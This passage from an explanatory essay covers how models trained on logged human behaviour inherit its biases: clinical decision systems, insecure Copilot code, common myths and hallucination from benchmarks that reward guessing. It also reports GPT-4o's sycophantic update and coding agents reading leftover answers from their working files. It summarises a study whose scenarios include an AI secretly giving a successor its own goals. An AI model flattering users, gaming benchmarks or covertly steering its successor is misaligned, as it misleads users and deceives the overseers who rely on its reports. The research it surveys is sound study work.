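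The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, but the researchers judged them too risky to use on patients. They could have repaired the asthma error, for example by retraining without asthma patients, but they worried that they could not inspect the networks for similar errors, such as predicting low risk for pregnant women because they, like the asthma patients, had received aggressive care. They chose logistic regression, a simpler model that had learned the same error, because they could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it.

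Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 of the project's patients, and it learned the asthma pattern again. It also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, probably for the same reason. *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) notes that such a model is useful to a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. An insurer wants to know how patients will fare under their usual care, which the log records.

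A policy that cloned the doctors' decisions would have sent asthma patients to intensive care. In this case, the frequency of treatment was a good guide, but the death rate was misleading. Similarly, a school crossing may have few collisions because nearly everyone slows down there, and a system that learned danger from collision counts could rate driving fast there as harmless.

### Moments and people that never reach the log

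Hospital staff often record a measurement only when they think it matters. In the pneumonia data, the heart rate is zero for 91 percent of patients, because staff entered zero when they assumed it was normal or had not measured it. No patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The model gave a lower risk to patients with no result for blood urea nitrogen, a blood test that can reveal kidney damage. Doctors probably do not order the test for people who look healthy, as Caruana and colleagues suggest.

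A recorder that saves video only after a trigger, such as hard braking, can distort the actions themselves. Let p(a) be the share of drivers who take action a, and let r(a) be the chance that the recorder saves it. The action's share of the log is then

p(a)r(a) / Σ p(b)r(b), summed over all actions b.

Suppose 90 percent of drivers slow down early when a pedestrian nears the kerb and 10 percent brake hard at the last moment. If the recorder saves every hard stop and 1 percent of everything else, hard stops make up 92 percent of the log (0.1 ÷ 0.109), and a policy cloned from it would usually brake late. Event-triggered recording is a sensible way to collect rare emergencies, but it misses the people who prevented one. Engineers who know the probability r that each kind of event is recorded can correct the shares by weighting each record by 1/r, unless r is zero for some kind of event.

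Relying on volunteers can have a similar effect. Suppose half of all drivers are cautious and use a phone on 20 percent of trips, while the other half use one on 60 percent. If 20 percent of the cautious drivers agree to carry a camera but only 5 percent of the others do, the cautious drivers make up four fifths of the volunteers. The log then records phone use on 28 percent of trips, although the true figure is 40 percent. The American study of everyday driving also relied on volunteers, so if careful people were more willing to join, it understated how often drivers are distracted.

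Assistance systems also skew logs of manual driving, which cover only the miles for which drivers left the system off. A driver might cover 1,000 miles in light traffic, using assistance for 90 percent of them, and 1,000 in heavy traffic, using it for 20 percent. If collisions happen once per million miles in light traffic and four times per million in heavy traffic, with or without assistance, the expected rate is about 3.7 per million for the manual miles and 1.5 for the assisted miles, only because more of the manual miles were in heavy traffic.

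| | Light traffic | Heavy traffic | Collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance on | 900 miles | 200 miles | 1.5 |
| Assistance off | 100 miles | 800 miles | 3.7 |

Assistance appears to prevent 58 percent of collisions but prevents none. The same effect may partly explain the lower collision rates in Tesla's European filing, which did not control for traffic density. A policy cloned from the manual miles would also learn from the wrong mix of states, with eight times as many miles in heavy traffic as in light traffic.

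### Ratings from people who choose to give them

Chatbot companies log users' approval when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or inclined to please the user. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after completing the release.

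OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This feedback is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it can also favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the new reward and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, but it did not publish a test that isolates the effect of the user ratings.

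OpenAI's explanation concerns what users tend to reward, but differences in who rates answers could add to the problem. Suppose an agreeable answer gets a thumbs-up from 4 percent of the users who see it and a thumbs-down from 1 percent, while a blunt answer gets 2 percent of each. The agreeable answer then has an approval rate of 80 percent among those who rated it and the blunt one 50 percent, even though at least 95 percent of users left no rating. The log would not show whether those users found the blunt answer more helpful.

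The timing of ratings also matters. Someone who asks whether to quit a job can rate the answer at once but won't know for months whether quitting was a mistake. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company's other evaluations also generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was weak confirmation because it measured approval and usage, much as the new training reward did.

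### Judging an action from other people's records

To predict how a new policy would perform, engineers often have only a log of what somebody else did. *Off-policy evaluation* is the general name for making such predictions, and its basic tool is *importance weighting*. If π is the new policy and μ the logging policy, each record gets the weight

w = π(a|s) / μ(a|s)

An action that the new policy would take ten times as often as the people in the log therefore counts ten times as much. For a single decision with a recorded outcome r, the estimated value of the new policy is the average of w × r over all N records. This gives the right answer on average because μ cancels:

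Σ μ(a|s) × [π(a|s)/μ(a|s)] × E[r|s,a] = Σ π(a|s) × E[r|s,a]

Suppose a log contains 10,000 records of one state, and the new policy always takes an action that people took 1 percent of the time. About 100 records get a weight of 100, and the other 9,900 get a weight of zero. If none of those 100 ended in harm, the true risk could still be as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That is far too few records to detect a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious collision.

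If nobody took the action, μ is zero and the weight is undefined. *Overlap* is the requirement that people in the log sometimes took every action the new policy would take. The asthma example has no overlap for sending patients home, because every asthma patient went to intensive care. An analyst could still estimate the risk of sending them home by assuming that they would fare like other patients, but the estimate would be 10 percent when the true risk is 20 percent.

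When a policy makes a sequence of decisions, the weight of a whole recording is the product of the ratios at each step. If a policy that always recommends a single treatment matches the doctor's choice 70 percent of the time, independently at each of 13 steps, it will match only about 1 percent of complete hospital stays, and the rest will get a weight of zero.

Hidden reasons for a decision remain a problem even when there is overlap. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a doctor whose choice depends partly on intuition that never enters the chart. If whatever the doctor noticed also affects the patient's survival, the estimate is biased. An analyst can instead assume a limit on how strongly hidden factors influence treatment and outcome, then calculate the range of values consistent with that limit. If the range is wide, hidden factors could account for the apparent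 benefit.

### The AI Clinician and its critics

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Treatment includes intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that raise blood pressure, but doctors disagree widely about the doses. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used records of 17,083 intensive care admissions to develop a system that recommends doses of both. They classified the patient's condition in each four-hour period as one of 750 states and let the system choose from 25 dose combinations. The scoring added 100 points if the patient survived and subtracted 100 if the patient died.

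The researchers then evaluated the policy on 79,073 admissions to other hospitals. Using importance weighting, they estimated its median value at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. Patients who happened to receive doses close to its recommendations had the lowest mortality. The policy tended to recommend less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave.

A few months earlier, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, had shown how misleading such evaluations can be. Their paper shares three authors with the AI Clinician paper. The researchers trained a similar sepsis policy and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of those patients had a weight above zero and so counted in the evaluation. Even for a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment, only 167 did.

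These 25 patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods compared with 13 for patients generally. Short stays were overrepresented because they offer fewer chances to disagree. One weighting method made never giving either treatment appear to be the best policy, because only patients who had received neither kept any weight, and they were the least ill to begin with.

Gottesman and colleagues also tested the argument that a policy must be good if patients do best when their doses match it. They found the same pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so for almost any low recommended dose, mortality rises as the dose given moves further from it. The low mortality among patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's recommendations is therefore weak evidence that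 its advice would save lives.

In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors in the AI Clinician paper too. They argued that importance weighting gives almost no weight to difficult cases in which the system would have acted differently from the doctors, while the doctors' score includes every patient who died despite good care. They also trained their own version and gave the example of a patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended level for hours while the system advised no treatment.

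In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) agreed that the no-drug estimate counts only the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician could not have benefited similarly, since it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. They had limited it to treatments that doctors used relatively often, and in 513 of the 750 states more than 5 percent of the recorded decisions matched its advice. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model, trained on only 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, and had picked out a single case.

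That last objection is fair, because the patient's chart shows little about the original system. The higher vasopressor doses show that the AI Clinician had not simply learned to do nothing, but they do not show that its score was accurate, since the weighting still counts patients more heavily if their doctors happened to agree with the system. The 5 percent figure is less reassuring for a whole stay than for a single decision. If 5 percent of doctors follow the advice at each of three steps, independently, only one patient in 8,000 receives all three recommended treatments.

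Both groups wanted caution before clinical use, and Komorowski and colleagues said the AI Clinician was nowhere near ready to direct drug doses. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) later began a safety assessment of the system by defining four clinical hazards in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. Reviewers can check a recommended treatment against these hazards even when no patient in the log received it.

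Jeter and colleagues also criticized the four-hour periods because a patient's blood pressure can collapse, respond to a vasopressor and return to normal within one of them. The summary may then show that a patient with normal pressure received a vasopressor, but not the emergency that prompted it. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours was coarse but called it a compromise with the available data.

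Later work supports the concern. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2026) got their best overall performance and stability with time steps of one or two hours. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* reports a simulated trial in which policies trained on fixed time steps adapted poorly when the time between decisions varied. Standard evaluation on records divided in a similar way could not detect this weakness.

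### The newest sepsis and stroke studies

Recent systems stay closer to what doctors do, but their evaluations still depend on very few patients. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (November 2026) trained a language model to imitate doctors' sepsis treatments. The model generates eight suggestions, and a second model, trained on patient outcomes, picks one. On a scale from −1 for death to +1 for survival, they estimate that the system scores 0.214 higher than the doctors, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.091 to 0.300.

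The *effective sample size* shows how much evidence lies behind such an estimate:

(Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size equals the number of patients when all the weights are equal, and it falls toward 1 when one patient has nearly all the weight. For this policy it was 1.9 out of 500, and one patient had two thirds of the total weight. The confidence interval looks far too narrow for so little evidence, partly because it leaves out the uncertainty from refitting the models.

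Even a simpler model that only predicted the doctors' treatments could not be evaluated reliably. Its effective sample size was 2.46, and the interval for its value ran from −0.819 to 0.896, nearly the whole scale. Small differences between a policy and the estimated logging policy multiply over a patient's stay. If the ratio of their treatment probabilities at each step averages 1 with a variance of 0.25, 14 independent steps reduce 500 patients to about 22 effective ones (500 ÷ 1.25¹⁴). Another policy in the comparison had an estimated value of 1.136, which is higher than if every patient had survived.

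Pei and colleagues also used a second estimator, which predicts outcomes with a fitted model instead of weighting the records, and their system did better under that one too. This adds less support than an independent estimate would, because the main estimator uses the same predictions. They say that their results do not establish a change in mortality, and they call for testing on future patients.

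A large log can still contain too little evidence to evaluate a policy. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluates policies for drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, using a registry of about 129,000 patients. In one analysis of 44,894 patients, the effective sample size was 93.6, or 0.21 percent, far below the common rule of thumb of at least 10 percent. Two estimates of the policy's value also differed by 0.055, well above the study's limit of 0.02. Adjusting the outcome measure for recorded confounding reduced the difference to 0.007, but it could not make up for how little data there was on treatments that doctors seldom gave.

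A 2025 sepsis study named OVISS, by Kalimouttou and colleagues, trained a system to choose when to start vasopressin, one of the vasopressors. According to *ABC’S of AI*, a commentary on the study, it covered more than 14,000 patients and projected that following the system would reduce the odds of death, with an odds ratio of 0.81. The commentary explains the *E-value*, which measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to produce such a result by itself. When deaths are common, a standard approximation takes the square root of the odds ratio, which gives a risk ratio of 0.9. Inverting that gives R = 1.11, and the E-value is

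R + √(R × (R − 1)) ≈ 1.46

An unrecorded factor could therefore explain the whole projected benefit if it were linked to both the timing of the drug and the risk of death, with a risk ratio of about 1.46 for each, beyond the factors the researchers adjusted for. A doctor's bedside impression that a patient is getting worse could plausibly have links that strong.

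## Language models that copy common mistakes

Public text also records what people did, so a language model trained to predict it learns their common mistakes. Computer code is a good place to look for this effect because researchers can often test automatically whether a program contains a particular flaw.

### How a common error becomes a likely output

A C program requests memory by calling malloc, which returns a null pointer if it can't allocate the memory. Using that pointer can crash the program. Careful programmers check for it, but some skip the check because malloc rarely fails. Suppose 70 percent of public C programs omit the check. A model that matched its training text would omit it 70 percent of the time, and if the model always chose the most likely option, it would omit the check every time.

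The surrounding code matters too, because it is part of the state. *SQL injection* is a flaw in programs that paste a user's text straight into a database command, which lets an attacker type in commands of their own. Suppose careful programmers wrote 40 percent of public projects and use the safe form 95 percent of the time, while careless ones wrote the rest and use it 20 percent of the time. The next database command is then safe with probability 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.5. If the file already contains one safe command, its author is probably careful, and the probability rises to

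(0.4 × 0.95² + 0.6 × 0.2²) ÷ 0.5 = 0.77

If the file already contains an unsafe command, the probability falls to 0.23. A model that predicts text well should therefore write worse code in a careless programmer's file.

### Early tests of Copilot

GitHub, a website where programmers share code, released Copilot in June 2021, a coding assistant that suggested code as the user typed. It used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code from the site.

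For *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) wrote 89 unfinished programs, each with a gap where an obvious completion could introduce a known security weakness. They asked for 25 suggestions per gap and obtained 1,689 usable programs. A code scanner and manual review found the weakness in about 40 percent of them.

Some weaknesses were much more common than others. In three C tasks that tested for unsafe use of a null pointer, 58 of 66 programs were vulnerable, often because they did not check whether malloc had returned null. Copilot also often hashed passwords with MD5, which programmers once considered secure and which still appears in old code. Its highest-scored suggestion was vulnerable in 39 percent of the tasks, so choosing it did little to screen out flaws.

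Pearce and colleagues suggest that Copilot reproduces the flaws that are most visible in public code. This is plausible, but they had no count of the flaws in the training data and could not vary that data. The 40 percent figure also comes from tasks designed to invite flaws, and the researchers did not check whether the programs did what the prompt asked.

They did vary the prompt. The table shows some of their results for a single SQL injection task.

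| Change to the prompt | Vulnerable suggestions |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 |
| Comment asks for the task "in a secure manner" | 10 of 25 |
| Comment says an SQL injection flaw is now fixed | 12 of 25 |
| Safe database function added above the gap | 0 of 18 |
| Unsafe database function added above the gap | 17 of 18 |

Asking for security did not help, although a difference of four suggestions in 25 could easily be chance. The nearby code had a far larger effect. Since the model was the same throughout, its training data alone cannot explain the jump from 0 to 94 percent. The example of careful and careless programmers predicts a change in this direction, but Copilot may have just repeated the closest pattern.

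### Comparisons with the programmers who erred

In *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022) took 153 security flaws that programmers had introduced into C and C++ projects and later repaired. For each one, they gave Copilot the file up to the point where the flaw began and let it continue. Copilot reproduced the flaw in 51 cases (33 percent) and wrote the repaired code in 39 (25 percent). In the other 63, it wrote different code, whose security they did not assess.

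The researchers conclude that Copilot is not as bad as human developers. Their sample cannot really support this, because it contains only places where a person went wrong, so the human error rate is 100 percent by construction. Suppose 20 percent of programmers would err at any given point. A second programmer, no more skilled than the first, would repeat only 20 percent of the sampled flaws and look five times better. So we can't tell from the 33 percent figure whether Copilot was safer than an average programmer.

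Copilot also had less information than the original programmers, who could consult other files in the project. This may explain some of its errors, particularly missing checks on incoming data. In cases of that type where Copilot wrote either the flaw or the repair, it always wrote the flaw. For integer overflow, where a number grows too large for the space reserved for it, Copilot wrote three repairs for every two flaws.

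Copilot also repaired newer flaws more often. It wrote the repair for 16 percent of the flaws published in 2017 and 41 percent of those published in 2019, but it reproduced the flaw at nearly the same rate for both years. If the older flaws were simply more common in its training text, one would expect Copilot to have reproduced them more often.

Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, ran a much larger test on errors that a programmer can fix by changing one statement. They collected 16,899 such bugs from Java projects and asked several models to continue the code from just before each one. The largest Codex model wrote the known bug 4,452 times and the known fix 2,267 times. The other 10,180 completions matched neither, and reviewers judged 90 percent of a sample of 401 to be wrong.

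The test used only lines where a person had made this kind of bug, which occurs about once in 1,600 lines of ordinary code. The results therefore don't show that Codex wrote two bugs for every correct line overall.

All the fixes dated from February 2019 or earlier, before OpenAI collected Codex's training data. Jesse and colleagues reason that if the training data included these projects, it most likely included the corrected versions, which should have made Codex more likely to produce the fix. The bugs may therefore have come from similar code elsewhere or from outdated copies, but nobody counted how many came from each.

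The bugs that Codex reproduced had also lasted longer. Developers took a median of 265 commits to fix them, compared with 106 for those where Codex wrote the fix. A long-lived bug has more time to spread into other code. But it may also have lasted because it looks correct, in which case it could mislead a model even if it appeared rarely.

The researchers then added a comment above the line, generated by a separate model that was given either the corrected line or the buggy one.

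| Prompt for the largest Codex model | Known bugs | Known fixes | Bugs per fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 4,452 | 2,267 | 1.96 |
| With a comment based on the fixed line | 5,329 | 5,149 | 1.03 |
| With a comment based on the buggy line | 6,072 | 3,880 | 1.56 |

A comment based on the fixed line reveals part of the answer, so some of the improvement in the ratio to 1.03 is expected. A comment based on the buggy line doesn't reveal the fix, but it also improved the ratio, perhaps because well-commented code tends to be better code. Most of the smaller models did worse with this second comment. Codex produced more known bugs with either comment than with none, because it matched the original programmer's code more often in general.

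Some bugs in model-written code have little to do with copying. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) examined faulty programs from three models and attributed 20.77 percent of them to misreading the prompt.

### Secure coding in 2025 and 2026

Newer tests run the finished program and attack it. In BaxBench, a 2025 benchmark, a model writes the server side of a web application. The 392 tasks combine 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks. A solution passes if it works and none of the benchmark's attacks succeeds. A successor, *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025), uses GPT-5 to write the applications, tests and attacks, and compares its tests and attacks with the expert-written originals. It adds 40 new applications, whose solutions a model is less likely to have seen in training.

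*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports three recent runs of the 28 BaxBench applications. When the prompt didn't mention security, 65 to 75 percent of the working programs withstood every attack. With security guidance, 83 to 91 percent did. Part of that higher range comes from a prompt that BaxBench's designers wrote to match its attacks, which a normal user could not do.

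Guidance also had a drawback. In one run, a system that automatically supplied security requirements raised the share of working programs that were secure from 65 to 86 percent. But the number of working programs fell from 26 to 21, so the number that were both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18.

*Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) gives stronger evidence that the prompt matters. Qwen3-8B, a small model, wrote safe C++ code 94.4 percent of the time when the prompt named weaknesses relevant to the task, and 14.1 percent of the time when it named random ones. In Java, the rates were 95.8 and 66.9 percent. The random list may have distracted the model, so 14.1 percent could understate how well it does without a list. Still, the same trained model produced both results, which shows it could write safe code but often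 didn't. Its training text may explain what it writes by default without limiting it to that. Fine-tuning for security can also change the default. In *SecPI* (2026), it raised the share of secure code on one benchmark by 22 to 30 percentage points.

Coding agents, which can read a project's files and run commands, still produce working code far more often than secure code on harder tasks. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* tested 21 combinations of agent and model on real-world tasks. By April 2026, the highest score for working code was 84.9 percent and the highest for secure code was 24 percent. Endor Labs sells security products, so it has an interest in finding a large gap.

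Some scores were also too high. Compagna (2026), who works on the same benchmark, found in *Recall Not Reasoning* that agents running newer models sometimes found answers left in their working files or recalled the published repair from memory. Security remained far behind after he corrected for this. An agent that recalls a repair is also copying people, but it is copying something safe.

The choice of framework can affect an application's security more than the choice of model. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) asked two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's newer Codex, to build the same web application without specifying how to secure it. They ran 33 attacks against the applications from 12 sessions and found that the scores depended mostly on the framework. A framework with safe defaults protects a program even when its author never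 considers the danger, so an agent that copies common usage of that framework copies the protection too.

How much better models now are than typical human programmers depends on the task. They are clearly ahead at finding some flaws. Ong and Vikati note that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws in decades-old code that human programmers had written and then overlooked. For writing new code, the size of any advantage is unclear, because these benchmarks compare models with one another. The human standard is not high. Asare and colleagues cite an industry report that found at least one vulnerability in 81 percent of 2,049 codebases, but that figure can't be compared with a model's score because a codebase is far larger than a benchmark task.

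### Common false beliefs

Outside programming, language models can also copy popular misconceptions. Suppose 60 percent of the passages that answer some health question repeat a myth. A small model that has learned little about the topic might give the myth a probability of 20 percent and spread the rest over vague or irrelevant answers. A larger model that predicts the text better would give the myth a probability closer to 60 percent, so its answers would be less truthful.

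*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested whether language models repeat common human mistakes. It used 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception, in 38 categories including health, law, finance and politics. The best model tested was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful.

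This fits the explanation that the models learned false answers from human text, but the experiment varied model size, not the frequency of any myth. People answered 94 percent of the questions truthfully, so most of them evidently don't share most of these misconceptions. But the relevant frequency is how often people write a claim in similar contexts, and people who know better may seldom write the correction.

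The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes 11 winning tasks and four likely causes. One is *unwanted imitation*, in which a model reproduces undesirable patterns from its training data. In the others, the model follows memorized text instead of its instructions, solves an easier task that resembles the intended one, or picks up a misleading pattern from the examples in its prompt. Worse performance by larger models therefore does not by itself show that they are copying human errors.

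The decline does not always continue. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance on six of the 11 tasks fell with model size at first and then recovered in still larger models. Adding one worked example to the prompt flattened the decline or turned it into a recovery on every task, and showing intermediate reasoning helped further. Neither change required new training, so imitation of the training text had not made the wrong answers inevitable.

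Lin and colleagues expected fine-tuning with goals other than imitation to help more than increasing model size alone, and later results support them. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was only slightly better than its predecessor on TruthfulQA before training on human feedback, and much better afterward. That training rewards answers that people rate highly, so it doesn't favor a myth for being common unless the raters believe it too.

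### Portrayals of AI

None of these studies changed how often an error appeared in the training text, but one experiment did change how often a different kind of content appeared. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and varied what the training text said about AI. They tested whether training a model on text about AI systems deceiving people or seeking power makes it more likely to choose such actions.

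The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the AI's own goals. The researchers call the second kind of choice *misaligned*. For each of 2,671 scenarios, they used other models to generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, in which an AI in a similar situation behaves well or badly. They generated none for the other 1,503, which they used to test whether the effect would spread.

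The researchers trained each model on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of higher-quality material. For some models, they added documents that made up about 1 percent of the text. They then trained all the models in the same way to act as chat assistants. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices.

| Training text | Scenarios with documents | Scenarios without | Scenarios with documents, after chat training |
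|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45 | 40 | 35 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 | 31 |
| Bad behavior added throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 |
| Bad behavior added in the second stage only | 67 | 60 | 45 |
| Good behavior added throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 |
| Good behavior added in the second stage only | 6 | 4 | 24 |

This is direct evidence that the content of training text can change behavior. Adding good behavior throughout cut misaligned choices by 36 percentage points, and the effect carried over to scenarios that the documents did not cover. Adding bad behavior throughout had an effect of only 6 points, which did not carry over.

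However, the amount of text does not predict the size of the effect. The model trained on documents about bad behavior throughout and the model trained on them only in the second stage received the same ones in that stage, but the first had also received about 5 billion tokens of them earlier. It still made fewer misaligned choices, 51 percent against 67 percent. After chat training, it made fewer than the model whose training text was unchanged. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behavior easier for later training to remove, but they have no firm explanation.

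The 45 percent score for unchanged text may reflect confusion as much as a tendency to misbehave. A model that guessed at random would score about 50 percent. So would a model that always picked the first action, because the researchers presented each pair in both orders, and the model with unchanged text had the strongest bias toward one position. Neither guessing nor a position bias would produce the drop to 9 percent.

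The study is also limited because the researchers trained each version only once, so the margins of error account for differences in prompt wording but not chance differences between training runs. The models are far smaller than leading systems, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task. Adding the good documents lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

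Good portrayals of AI did not need to outnumber the rest. The filter for text about AI removed about 46 billion tokens from the web text, roughly nine times the amount of good portrayals the researchers added. The content of the portrayals seems to have mattered more than their quantity. In a separate test, the researchers added about 880 million tokens of fiction with kindly AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. These stories reduced misaligned choices much less than a smaller set of documents, about 500 million tokens, that described what an AI does in high-stakes situations like those in the test.

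## Language models and safe answers that are rare in the data

The helpful documents in Tice and colleagues' experiment showed an AI acting safely in particular situations. Ordinary training data contain few examples of some other safe responses. People who don't know a fact seldom write that they don't know it, datasets of helpful answers contain few refusals, and most conversations are not emergencies.

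A model may fail to give one of these responses because its data did not teach the response (a *missing example*), or because it learned the response but further training rewarded a different one (a *wrong incentive*). Better coverage in the data fixes only the first problem.

### Why models state facts they have not learned

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They call such plausible falsehoods *hallucinations* and argue that models would produce them even if the training text contained no false statements.

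The argument compares writing with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random errors. Any language model can take it if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible wrong answers. If the model misjudges a share m of the statements, the share of errors in its own writing is at least

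2m − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of acceptable answers. A birthday question has two acceptable answers, the right date and "I don't know," and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is 2/364, or about 0.005. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the difference between how often the model's output passes the 1/E threshold and how often real text does. A model that misjudges 10 percent of birthday statements and has a δ of zero would write false ones at least 19 percent of the time.

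Ordinary training keeps δ small. If δ were large, rescaling the probabilities of everything above the threshold would lower the model's loss, so training would make that change. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would match the training text badly.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them. For facts like these, the paper ties the error rate to the *singleton rate* s, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. This relies on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample of text appear only once, about a fifth of the next birthdays will be new. A model that states birthdays as often as the text does must therefore produce some that it never saw.

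With N training examples, the error rate is, with at least 99 percent probability, no lower than

s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For s = 0.2 and δ = 0, the bound is about 19 percent with a billion examples but only 8 percent with a million, because the third term shrinks slowly as the number of examples grows. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, gave an earlier bound that didn't cover questions or "I don't know" answers. The new bound allows the training text to contain such answers, so including them doesn't by itself remove the problem.

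These errors differ from the popular myths in TruthfulQA, where the model repeats false claims that people wrote. Here every writer may be correct, but the model copies how often they state a date without having the information that allowed them to state it. Public text also overrepresents people who know the answer, since someone who has never heard of Adam Kalai has no reason to write about his birthday.

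The bound applies to a model that has just been trained on general text. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered using a database of answers and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know." Later training could make a language model behave more like this program, but the model would then match the text less closely.

### How grading rewards a guess

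Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A guess with a 30 percent chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing is the best strategy however small the chance.

Suppose two models both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the remaining 40. The second guesses on all 40 and gets four right, so it ranks higher, 64 to 60, despite giving 36 false answers. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer with some false content.

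Their remedy is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and to state the threshold t in the question's instructions. If the answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A test-taker should therefore answer only when more than t confident.

| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 9 (t = 0.9) |
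|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.30 | −0.40 | −6.00 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.50 |

The table also shows why more examples of "I don't know" would not be enough. Engineers could fine-tune a model on thousands of them until it declined every question it had less than an even chance of answering correctly. If they then trained it by reinforcement learning with no penalty for errors, a guess with a 30 percent chance of being right would receive a higher reward on average than declining, and training would push the model back toward guessing. Extra examples might slow this, but guessing would still receive the higher reward.

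Kalai and colleagues want the penalty for wrong answers built into the benchmarks developers already compete on, since a few separate hallucination tests cannot outweigh many tests that reward guessing. Letting a model search the web helps when the search succeeds, but when it fails, the same grading still rewards guessing. Their argument about grading rests on mathematics and a survey of benchmarks. They did not train otherwise identical models under the two scoring rules, so how much of today's guessing comes from benchmark scores remains uncertain.

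### How often models guessed in late 2026

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a firm that evaluates AI models, built *AA-Omniscience*, a test that does penalize errors. The original version has 6,000 difficult questions, each with a short exact answer, on 42 topics such as law, health and software. Models get no search tools, and the prompt states that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

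The firm's *hallucination rate* is

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

In other words, it measures how often a model gave a wrong answer when it did not get a question right. It is easy to mistake for the share of a model's answers that are false, which is usually much lower.

According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the hallucination rate in November was 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October figures for several rivals. The table combines these with the firm's net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. For Claude Opus 5.5, the first three columns are calculated from its net score of 48 and hallucination rate.

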